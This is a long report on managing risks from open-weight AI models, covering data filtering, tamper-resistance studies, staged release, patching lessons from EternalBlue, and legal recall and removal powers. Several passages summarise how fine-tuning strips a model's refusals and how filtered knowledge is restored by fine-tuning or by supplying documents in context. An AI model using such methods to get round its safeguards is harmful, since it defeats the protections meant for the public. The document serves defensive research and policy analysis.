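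The researchers gave the filtered models a multiple-choice test on topics related to biological weapons. The questions are harmless in themselves. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could get right from the answer options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the alternatives. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance, but they did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

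The team then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the filtered models on biology papers. The models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps (small adjustments to the weights) and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand.

Most people who make derivatives have no interest in weapons, so the effect of harmless fine-tuning also matters. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles, the filtered ones still lacked the dangerous knowledge. Circuit breaking, a safeguard added late in training that makes a model scramble its own processing of dangerous text, quickly stopped working. Models derived from a filtered model should therefore mostly lack the knowledge too, even if their makers don't know about the filtering.

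### How high the barrier is

Each 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which would cost roughly $140 at an assumed rental price of $4 per GPU-hour. The 300 million tokens it used are about 0.06% of what the model originally trained on. O'Brien and colleagues admit that this is not very much, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands.

Deep Ignorance suggests that the harder part would be getting the data. The multiple-choice test and its accompanying documents cost over $200,000 to produce, and they are only a harmless stand-in. Someone who wanted to teach a model real weapons work might need experts to collect and check the text. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how much data an attacker would need, or of what quality. Only one attacker would have to pay for it, because whoever restores the knowledge can share the altered copy.

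A person can also get around the filter without changing any weights, by giving the model the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract. This is a serious gap now that many models can search the web.

This gap may be smaller than it looks, since a person who can find the right paper could read it themselves. Casper and colleagues add that experts are better than novices at finding answers in their own field, so a model without that knowledge may also search badly. They knew of no direct test of this in large models. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the supplied abstracts, and it worked alongside filtering. But no combination of defences held up against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

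O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology to the training text, hoping that a misinformed model would be harder to correct than an ignorant one. This made little difference, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that even false biology taught the models enough of the subject's vocabulary to guess better.

### Making refusals harder to remove

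Other researchers have tried to protect the safeguards that developers add in a later round of training. One method, TAR, simulates attacks during that round and adjusts the weights so that the safeguard survives them. The researchers who propose such methods often report that they withstand fine-tuning on thousands of harmful examples. But Casper and colleagues report that even the best methods lasted only a few hundred steps of fine-tuning when other teams tested them.

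The broadest of these outside tests is *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which subjected 21 open-weight models, five of them with extra defences, to nine kinds of tampering. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general ability. This rule is sensible because a model that complies with every request is of little use to a criminal if it has lost its general ability.

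All 21 models failed, scoring at least 0.74 under the worst attack on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means full and convincing help with harmful requests. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12 but also hurt the model's general performance. Even before any attack, the model scored about 18% on the general test with TAR, compared with 45% without it. Part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but the model also got more questions wrong. In preliminary tests, models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights were about as easy to tamper with as small ones.

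Some of the defences did better against a weaker attack, in which only 2% of the fine-tuning data was harmful. After careful tuning, one of them cut a model's score under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Such methods might help a business that fine-tunes a model on messy data avoid accidentally damaging its safeguards, but they would do little against someone trying to remove those safeguards.

Hossain and colleagues did not test filtering, so the direct comparison in *Deep Ignorance* is still the best evidence that filtering lasts longer. Casper co-wrote both papers and the review of open problems, so the three are less independent than papers from separate teams would be. Most of the failed defences came from other groups, but Casper worked on one of them.

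### Does filtering hold up in other models?

Nobody seems to have published a similar experiment on a model as large as the ones people now worry about. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. The newer studies of language models mostly used even smaller models, but they trained several sizes, which gives some idea of the trend with size.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a safe substitute for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. They removed individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents, so an article on farming that mentions a disease would lose only that passage. Their largest model was about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents was much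 less effective, leaving a model about as good as an unfiltered one trained with one-thirtieth of the computing power. Both methods worked better as models grew. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports a similar trend in models of up to 3 billion weights that learn from proteins instead of text, where withholding viral proteins tended to reduce the larger models' performance on viruses more.

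These results are for models that nobody has tampered with. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned theirs on medical papers, the larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to their original training to recover. At the largest size, removing words and phrases still took 13 times as much fine-tuning to undo as "unlearning", which trains a finished model to forget. Removing documents took only 1.5 times as much.

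Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text, and after every 50 ordinary training steps they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers it took to make each model as good at predicting such papers as an unfiltered one:

| Weights in the model | Tokens to undo filtering alone | Tokens to undo filtering and suppression |
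|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 1,580,000 |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 2,090,000 |

The trend for suppression is encouraging, especially since the researchers suppressed the largest model more gently than the others. But undoing the filtering in that model still took only a hundred thousand tokens, about the length of one novel. Glarou and Jaggi also tested Rathi and Radford's method of removing words and phrases. In a model with 1.03 billion weights, undoing it took only about 1.5 times as much fine-tuning as undoing unlearning, far below the 13 times that Rathi and Radford had found in a somewhat larger model.

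One novel is hard to reconcile with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, though the studies measured different things. A model can probably learn to predict the style and vocabulary of medical papers long before it can answer difficult questions about them. The *Deep Ignorance* models were also nearly seven times as large and had a different subject removed. A developer's claim that a model resists a certain amount of fine-tuning means little unless the developer also defines recovery. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), which includes tests on the *Deep Ignorance* models, argues that even removing the information completely doesn't guarantee resistance.

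*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an alternative to filtering in which the developer steers unwanted knowledge into a particular set of weights during training and can then remove those weights. Restoring the knowledge took as many fine-tuning steps as it did after strict filtering.

### Why it works for virology and not for manners

Filtering seems to work best on knowledge that depends on precise facts. A model can't easily infer how a particular virus behaves in the laboratory, and only a small share of documents contain that information. It needs no special facts to be rude or willing to help with a crime. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is why researchers who filtered toxic text got disappointing results. Some of those researchers' filtered models were even easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones, perhaps because a model needs some exposure to bad behaviour to recognise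 it.

Rathi and Radford tested whether a model trained without data on a dangerous subject can still learn to refuse questions about it. They trained their models to refuse medical questions. The model that had never seen medical words refused these questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests, probably because it only had to detect that a question was unfamiliar. The model trained without whole medical documents did worse, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

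Narrow topics are harder to filter than whole fields, according to Casper and colleagues' review of the evidence. This is probably because a model can infer missing information from related material. A model trained on all of virology except the papers on one virus has already learned most of the background to those papers. The developer can remove more of the field, but this makes the model less useful to people working on vaccines. In Glarou and Jaggi's study, models with medicine removed also became somewhat worse at biology.

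Computer security may be the worst case for filtering training data. Finding a flaw in a program takes the same skill whether the person wants to fix it or exploit it, and much of that skill is ordinary programming. Removing every document about software flaws would probably produce a model that writes less secure code and can still learn to attack software. Casper and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. It matters because hacking was the ability that worried the US government about Fable 5.

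### Attacking gpt-oss before releasing it

A developer can also assume that its safeguards will fail and measure what a criminal could then do with the model. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b this way before releasing it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test.

They imagined an attacker who had technical skill, suitable data and over a million dollars for computing, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. Additional training easily reduced the model's refusals to near zero and left its other abilities intact, so the case for releasing it had to depend on its capabilities rather than its refusals.

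For biology, the researchers trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist data. It improved a lot, partly because it had stopped refusing. On OpenAI's own tests, it beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, by one point on one test and scored lower on the rest. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and 3–5 points higher than an open DeepSeek model.

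Fine-tuning for cyberattacks achieved very little. No version of gpt-oss could complete a simulated attack on a network without hints, and neither could o3. The models mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing their time badly or abandoning a promising approach too early. This was reassuring in August 2025, but these general skills have since improved, as Kimi K3's results on a similar test showed.

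"Worst case" is a slightly misleading name for this test, because Wallace and colleagues had fairly little training data and used simple tools. They also didn't try adding back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the training text. By contrast, the comparison with other open models probably overstates the relative danger of gpt-oss, because the team didn't fine-tune those models.

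The study also includes evidence about partial filtering. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets roughly in half for gpt-oss, but the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data had not been reduced in this way. Casper and colleagues cite this as a case in which filtering was ineffective, but halving a dataset doesn't remove a subject from it. Important facts appear in many documents, and a model that is trained on a fact 50 times instead of 100 will probably still learn it. The result suggests that partial filtering doesn't work, but it doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*.

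### Releasing a model in stages

Even with careful testing, developers can't predict everything that millions of users will try. They can learn more by giving people access gradually and publishing the weights last. Because nobody can undo that last step, Tse and colleagues conclude that developers of open models should leave a larger margin of safety and act on warning signs sooner than the provider of a hosted model would need to.

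Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes how the stages might work. A company could first offer the model through its own servers, where it can monitor use. It could also let customers fine-tune the model there, and give vetted security teams early access so they can prepare. At each stage it would choose the most open option that the evidence supports. If something went wrong before the last stage, the company could still withdraw the model from everyone, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

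Before publishing the weights of its Inkling models, Thinking Machines ran its own safety tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned the models to find their worst-case abilities. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. The company had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but it also said that Inkling was not among the most capable models, which makes the conclusion easier to believe. Thinking Machines regards filtering as an open research question.

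The UK AI Security Institute is more optimistic about filtering. In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, its researchers' best guess is that two techniques are especially important, choosing the training data carefully and running audits in which testers get full access to the model, so that they can try fine-tuning it as an attacker would. Some of the institute's staff worked on *Deep Ignorance*, so its high opinion of filtering isn't independent support. The institute also recommends staged release, and it thinks that taking down a harmful open model and offering a safer replacement can still slow the harmful model's spread.

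Staged release is weaker if everyone knows the weights are coming, because a criminal has little reason to misuse a monitored model in March if an unmonitored copy will be available in June. The early stages will therefore reveal accidents, impatient criminals and unexpected abilities better than they reveal planned misuse. They also can't last long. Thinking Machines warns that the stages must move quickly enough for what defenders learn to remain relevant, and a competitor may publish something similar in the meantime.

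Casper and colleagues discuss ways to give users part of a model while the developer keeps control. The developer could keep some of the weights on its own server so that the downloaded part is useless alone. But users would have to wait for the two parts to communicate, and nobody knows how easily an attacker could reconstruct the missing part. The developer could also publish encrypted weights that work only with its help. So far this is practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, a tiny fraction of the size of gpt-oss-120b.

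## EternalBlue: protecting the targets when a tool cannot be retrieved

On April 14, 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, a stolen US National Security Agency (NSA) tool for exploiting a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Anyone could download and copy it, as they can an open-weight model, and nobody has retrieved it. But EternalBlue works only against computers that still have the flaw, so defenders could make it less dangerous without finding any copies.

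### From the patch to NotPetya

Microsoft had fixed the flaw in newer versions of Windows a month earlier, on March 14, according to Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017). The NSA had known about the flaw for years without telling the company, and reportedly warned it only after learning of the theft. Without that warning, Microsoft probably would not have had a patch ready when the tool became public.

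WannaCry began to spread on May 12, 59 days after the patch. It used EternalBlue to copy itself between computers, locked their files and demanded payment in Bitcoin. It affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report by the National Audit Office, which audits British government spending. That evening a security researcher found that WannaCry tried to contact a certain web address before locking a computer, and stopped if it got a reply. He registered the address, which worked as a kill switch.

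The kill switch disabled WannaCry but not EternalBlue. On June 27 attackers used the same tool in NotPetya, which hit Ukrainian ministries, banks and electricity firms and spread to companies in other countries. NotPetya could also use passwords from an infected computer to reach patched ones on the same network, so one unpatched computer could endanger the rest. Many of its first victims were infected through a compromised update to Ukrainian accounting software, so installing every update immediately can also carry a risk.

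### WannaCry in the English health service

WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services for the National Health Service (NHS) in England. At 34 of them, it locked staff out of their devices. The other 46 had shut down systems as a precaution or couldn't get data from infected trusts. Five trusts had to send some emergency patients elsewhere. WannaCry also infected 595 family doctors' practices.

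The NHS identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at about 19,494. At least 139 patients with urgent referrals for possible cancer had an appointment cancelled. No organisation reported harm to a patient, though nobody seems to have looked for it systematically. The government didn't know how much the disruption had cost.

Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, for which the March patch was available. On March 17 and again on April 28, the health service's technology agency had told trusts to install it. But the agency couldn't force them to, and the government had no formal way of checking whether they had. Before the attack, the agency had inspected the cyber-security of 88 trusts, and all 88 failed.

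Carelessness doesn't fully explain the infections. The National Audit Office found no clear relationship between whether a trust was infected and how inspectors rated its leadership. Infected trusts tended to be large, and some said they had struggled to combine computer systems after hospitals merged. Correctly configured firewalls would have protected even unpatched trusts.

The attack made people hurry to patch their systems. By the evening of Sunday, May 14, 44% of family doctors' practices had applied the necessary patches. Microsoft also released a patch for Windows XP, which it no longer supported but about 5% of the health service's computers and equipment still used.

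### Patching as a recall of the flaw

As with the Takata airbag repairs, only some of the affected machines get a software patch, and the rest can stay vulnerable for years. A scan in the summer of 2017 got responses from 258,000 computers on the internet through the Windows feature that EternalBlue attacked, and 60,000 of them (23%) were still vulnerable, according to International Business Times' *EternalBlue Exploit*. The security company Avast used data from its customers' scans to put the number of unpatched PCs at 38 million or more. The figures differ so much partly because most PCs are behind a router or firewall, where an internet scan can't reach them.

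Kopriva (2022), in *EternalBlue 5 years after WannaCry and NotPetya*, found 5,565 vulnerable machines connected directly to the internet. The exact size of the fall since 2017 is uncertain because the search engine he used works differently from the 2017 scan, but the search engine's own records also showed a large improvement over several years. Dark Reading's *EternalBlue Longevity Underscores Patching Problem* (2020) reported that more than 100 sources were still using EternalBlue every day, three years after it became public. An attempt takes almost no effort, so this shows that the tool was still in circulation, not that it still worked well.

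Patching a computer protects it against every copy of EternalBlue, including those on private drives that takedowns can't reach. A hacker who loses a copy can download another in seconds, but can't undo the patch on someone else's computer.

Incomplete patching can even stop a program that spreads by itself. Suppose that each infected computer would infect *R* others if nobody had the patch. If a share *c* of computers have it, each infected computer infects only *R*(1 − *c*) others, and the outbreak shrinks if

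*R*(1 − *c*) < 1.

If *R* is 5, patching more than 80% of computers is enough. Vaccination against a contagious disease works the same way. But the formula assumes that patched machines are spread evenly, and a hospital where nobody has installed the patch gets little protection from a high national average. The formula also doesn't apply to a criminal who picks one victim and breaks in directly.

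### Adapting to AI

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues propose a similar approach to AI. They distinguish measures that change what AI models can do, or who can get them, from measures that reduce the harm once an ability has spread. They call the second kind adaptation and compare it to building flood defences in addition to cutting carbon emissions.

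"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" groups adaptations by when they interrupt the harm. Avoidance makes the harmful act harder or riskier to attempt, for example by prosecuting attackers. Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed, as patches do. Remedy limits the damage after an attack has succeeded, as English hospitals did when they switched to pen and paper or sent ambulances elsewhere.

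The main argument for protecting the targets is that controlling models will get harder. Training a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper, so a rule that covered every capable model would eventually have to cover very small companies and perhaps individuals. Controls also block good uses, such as students learning virology. A well-defended society can let more people use capable models.

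This is a strong argument for adaptation as a complement, which is all Bernardi and colleagues claim for it. They don't assess whether their suggested defences would work, and they admit that AI may create problems faster than institutions can respond. Britain took decades to act on smoking after people understood it was harmful. Some damage may also be permanent even if the response is only slightly late.

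One of their recommendations is to use the best models for defence while most attackers have only weaker ones. Even a temporary lead could be useful if the best models can find and fix flaws before widely available models can exploit them.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the head start

Anthropic began the largest attempt at this on April 7, 2026, when it announced Project Glasswing (Anthropic, 2026). The company said its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, instead of releasing it. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in June the company added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic expected many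 other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners used the model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic doesn't appear to have said how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners have fixed.

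Anthropic's own scans of open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain, give a better idea of the completion rate. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the company's count in May, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated it:

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
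| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog tripled even though the completion rate doubled. Maintainers fixed about 100 flaws a month over this period, and at that rate the backlog would take nearly four years to clear. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without an outside check and some will be false alarms. Maintainers also presumably fix the worst flaws first. But Anthropic's models had found almost 38,000 possible flaws, and most of those had not yet reached a maintainer.

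Patching is now limited by how fast people can work. Security firms have to confirm that each flaw is real, and then a maintainer has to write a fix that doesn't break anything else. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies that used another Claude model on their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely, Anthropic says, because they didn't have to go through outside volunteers. Product recalls likewise work best for units still in the manufacturer's warehouses.

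The harshest outside assessment is *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws. It counts only 217 fixes because it uses Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws instead of Anthropic's total of 629. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) repeats the lower number. VulnCheck compares the 217 fixes with all 38,000 possible flaws, which seems unfair because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them.

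VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it could trace to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. That may be true, but the project aims to fix flaws before anyone exploits them, so the number would also be low if the project were working.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service and confirmed six as minor flaws, with nine still undecided. Anthropic says that 94% of the findings that outside firms reviewed were real. Both results can be true because the newer service leaves more of the checking to maintainers. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the 94% includes duplicates and real flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, so it overstates the share of findings that lead to safer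 software.

Each of the 629 patches protects a computer only after somebody installs it, as was the case in 2017. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a serious flaw that an Anthropic researcher had reported in Linux, the operating system on most servers. Linux's developers fixed it in mid-October, but on October 31 two of the main suppliers of Linux, Ubuntu and Red Hat, still listed their versions as vulnerable, so their customers couldn't simply install a finished update.

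The head start wasn't fully exclusive either, since unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview the day it was announced. It also favours large organisations. David Lindner, the security executive who had called that leak inevitable, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that smaller companies might not keep up with attacks that use AI.

Still, several hundred repaired flaws are better than none, and the partners have probably fixed many more. Thinking Machines points out that a model held back today can become less risky as defences improve. But the lead over open models lasts only months, so defenders need to use that time to install patches as well as find flaws.

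### Targets that nobody can patch

Computers can be hard to update. In 2017 some hospital scanners had Windows XP built in, and the National Audit Office found that NHS trusts couldn't update them without the manufacturers, whose support was often poor. Trusts could disconnect the scanners from the network, but then staff might have to move the results by hand. Factories and power stations also have equipment designed to last for decades, and stopping it to install new software can be expensive or dangerous.

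No software patch can protect voters' trust from fakes. Bernardi and colleagues suggest labelling authentic photographs, teaching people to recognise fakes and, in extreme cases, rerunning an election, as Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have done for various reasons. But some voters may trust the second result no more than the first. If people learn that any recording could be fake, politicians can also dismiss genuine ones.

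Human immunity takes longer to improve than software. COVID-19 vaccines were developed extraordinarily fast, but the first ones still reached the public about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, and many countries waited much longer for supplies. Defenders against a biological weapon therefore need to stop the attacker before the weapon is built.

Screening orders for synthetic DNA is one way to do this. Laboratories commonly buy custom DNA from specialist companies. Companies that screen compare each order with the sequences of dangerous viruses and toxins and, if it matches, check that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. In Bernardi and colleagues' terms, this is avoidance, because it restricts something the attacker needs. It works whether the attacker got advice from a hosted model, an altered open model or a textbook, and it requires a limited number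 of companies to act instead of billions of people.

Screening software needs patches too. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that some screening programs missed them. The programs' makers released updates that caught most of the redesigned toxins.

At the start of 2026, many large suppliers screened voluntarily, but no US federal law required every supplier to do so. A 2024 federal policy would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. Britain had voluntary guidance, and in December 2025 the European Commission proposed making screening compulsory in the EU.

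Voluntary screening has a weakness that patching doesn't. An attacker can't use unpatched computers to break into patched ones, at least when they are on separate networks. But even if 95% of DNA suppliers screen their orders, a customer they turn away can still try the other 5%.

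## The EU recall power and the DeepSeek removal order: what the law can reach

European law provides for the recall of AI models, but nobody could fully recall weights that people have already downloaded. *Article 93*, published by the AI Act Service Desk, lets the European Commission request that a provider of a general-purpose model, such as Claude or Kimi K3, "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The US government has ordered its own agencies to remove the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, which is a more modest goal and easier to achieve.

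### From an evaluation to a fine

The Commission can first ask a provider for documents. If the documents don't show whether the provider is complying with the AI Act, or if the model may pose a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model. Systemic risk is the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August 10, sets out how the European Commission evaluates AI models. The Commission can demand the weights, the source code and the same access to the model that the provider's own staff have. It can also require the provider to switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators did. Evaluators need these powers less for an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights.

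The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may then open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. It can reopen the matter if the provider breaks its commitments or the model's risks change significantly. The power to reopen could be useful for open weights, because people may find new ways to alter a model years after its release.

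The Commission can make a request without holding the dialogue first. It can request measures to reduce a risk only after its evaluation has raised serious concern. For a withdrawal or recall, Article 93 requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, this would let the Commission request a recall without evaluating the model, though a court would probably expect good evidence.

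If a provider intentionally or negligently fails to comply with the Commission's request, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider first gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages. The Commission normally has five years from the conduct in question to impose the fine. Steps in the investigation restart that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends before the EU's Court of Justice.

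This procedure is slower than the spread of weights, but the implementing regulation also allows interim measures. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the Act, the Commission can keep a model off the market without first opening proceedings. This may be the more useful power for an open-weight model, provided the Commission uses it before release.

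The Commission gained the power to fine these providers in August 2026 and doesn't appear to have announced any request for a withdrawal or recall since then. This is weak evidence of how it will use the power, because only a few months have passed and a structured dialogue could take place in private.

### What a provider could do to comply

Article 93 uses the word "recall" for models, but the Act defines it only for AI systems. The natural solution is to apply the same definition to models, so that disabling a model would count as a recall. A provider can disable a hosted model in an evening, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

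The developer of an open-weight model would first have to delete its own download page, which is only a withdrawal. It could then ask hosting sites to remove other people's copies, publish a warning, and write to anyone who had registered to download the model. Meta, for example, has asked people for names and contact details before letting them download Llama.

A developer might also try to end users' permission to run the model. Meta's Llama licence requires users to delete the model if Meta terminates the licence, but Meta can terminate it only if the user breaks the terms. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b under a standard open-source licence whose copyright permission cannot be revoked. OpenAI could ask users to delete that model, but anyone who had followed the licence could lawfully refuse.

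All this would probably count as a recall even if most copies survived, because the Act defines a recall by its aim, and no product recall retrieves everything. The provider could still argue that a recall with no prospect of working isn't "appropriate", and that the Commission should request only a withdrawal. No court seems to have ruled on either argument.

The Commission can fine a provider only for intentional or negligent breaches, so it would struggle to punish one for failing to delete files on strangers' computers. It could still fine the provider for failures before the release, such as not assessing the model's systemic risks. That threat may prevent more harm than the recall power, because it gives developers a reason to be careful while they still have the only copy.

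California's legislators faced the same problem in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of very large models to be able to shut them down. Developers of open models objected that they couldn't shut down other people's copies. The bill's sponsor then limited the duty to copies under the developer's control, which made it workable but excluded weights that others had downloaded. The governor vetoed the bill for other reasons.

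Article 93 is even harder to apply to derivatives. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The fine-tuning that turned LLaMA into Vicuna took roughly one seven-hundredth of what LLaMA's training did. Most people who remove a model's safeguards would therefore not be providers, and the Commission could not send them a request under Article 93.

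### Removing DeepSeek from government computers

The US government had a much easier task with DeepSeek because it controlled the computers it wanted to clear. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed Exclusion and Removal Order #2026-01 on July 24, 2026. The notice appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on October 20, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026).

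The order rests on a 2018 law about security risks in the technology that agencies buy. Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG* traces that law to a 2017 directive against software from the Russian company Kaspersky. The first order under the 2018 law, in September 2025, required the intelligence agencies to remove products made by Acronis, a Swiss software company, from their systems.

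Mullin's order requires civilian agencies to keep DeepSeek and its products out of their purchasing, including lists of approved products and online marketplaces. Agencies must also remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations" (quoted in Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors*, 2026).

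IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) describes the purchasing ban as covering only DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products, but the removal requirement as also covering other companies' tools built on DeepSeek. Under a literal reading, an agency could buy such a tool but would then have to remove it. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) presumably didn't intend this, and The Straits Times' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* reports that the purchasing ban covers these tools too.

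The order applies to departments such as the Treasury and State, but not to their national security systems. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) explains that the Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence have issued separate, narrower orders. Private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). The underlying federal regulation, published on eCFR, extends such orders outside government only to federal contractors and subcontractors.

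Both requirements took effect immediately. Agencies had 60 days to request an exception or more time if they had a compelling reason, such as a threat to their most important work. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency decides on these requests in writing, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). The order doesn't make the starting date clear, according to Tamindir's *DeepSeek, ABD Devlet Kurumlarında Yasaklandı* (2026), but if the 60 days ran from Mullin's signature, they ended on September 22, about four weeks before the order became public. Contractors whose contracts include the relevant clause must check for DeepSeek products and report any they find within three business days.

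The removal order resembles a recall because it aims to take a product out of use, but the holder carries it out instead of the maker. DeepSeek doesn't have to do or pay anything. The government doesn't need to persuade strangers to cooperate, because it can instruct its own staff and refuse to pay its contractors.

### Finding what was built on DeepSeek

Even an owner can have trouble finding every copy. Mint's *US bans DeepSeek from government systems* names Snowflake, Vercel and OpenRouter among the American companies that use DeepSeek's models in their services. OpenRouter passes users' requests to models from many developers, so an agency could be using DeepSeek through a supplier without knowing it.

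The scope of "developed using" is also unclear. The phrase almost certainly covers R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that the American company Perplexity fine-tuned to answer questions censored in China. It is less clear whether it covers a model trained partly on R1's answers. It might even cover ordinary software that a programmer wrote with DeepSeek's help, which nobody could detect by inspecting the program. Gabrielle Hempel of the security company Exabeam says in ITPro's *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* that the wording raises significant questions about where software comes from. Because many derivatives are poorly documented, agencies will often have to rely on what suppliers tell them.

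DHS doesn't appear to have published how many products agencies found or removed under the order. MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* reports that DHS was worried about users' data and prompts reaching servers in China. This is a good reason to ban DeepSeek's app, but it applies much less to a copy of the weights on an agency's own server, which wouldn't normally send anything to China.

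Katie Moussouris, the security executive who reviewed the report on Fable 5, considers the order too broad for this reason, according to Tamindir. DHS added that the models may contain malware or other weaknesses, but the example it gave was a set of flaws in the iPhone app, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*. A model could still have faults that are hard to find by testing, so a cautious government might reasonably avoid running it even on its own servers.

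### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has gone further than ordering removal and has made companies destroy models. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement, after disgorgement, which means making a company give up illegal profits. The FTC did this because companies had obtained or used people's data improperly, not because the models had dangerous abilities.

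The first well-known case involved Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete those photos and the facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. The company, by then called Paravision, said its newest model didn't use this data. It could therefore obey the order and still sell facial recognition.

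In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo settled government allegations that their weight-loss app for children as young as eight had collected children's data without proper parental consent. They paid $1.5 million and had to destroy any models or algorithms built with data they had collected illegally.

The FTC's 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid comes closest to dealing with copies held by others. Rite Aid had used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and the system flagged many innocent customers. The FTC banned the company from using such surveillance for five years. Rite Aid also had to delete the images and any models developed from them, and tell third parties to do the same.

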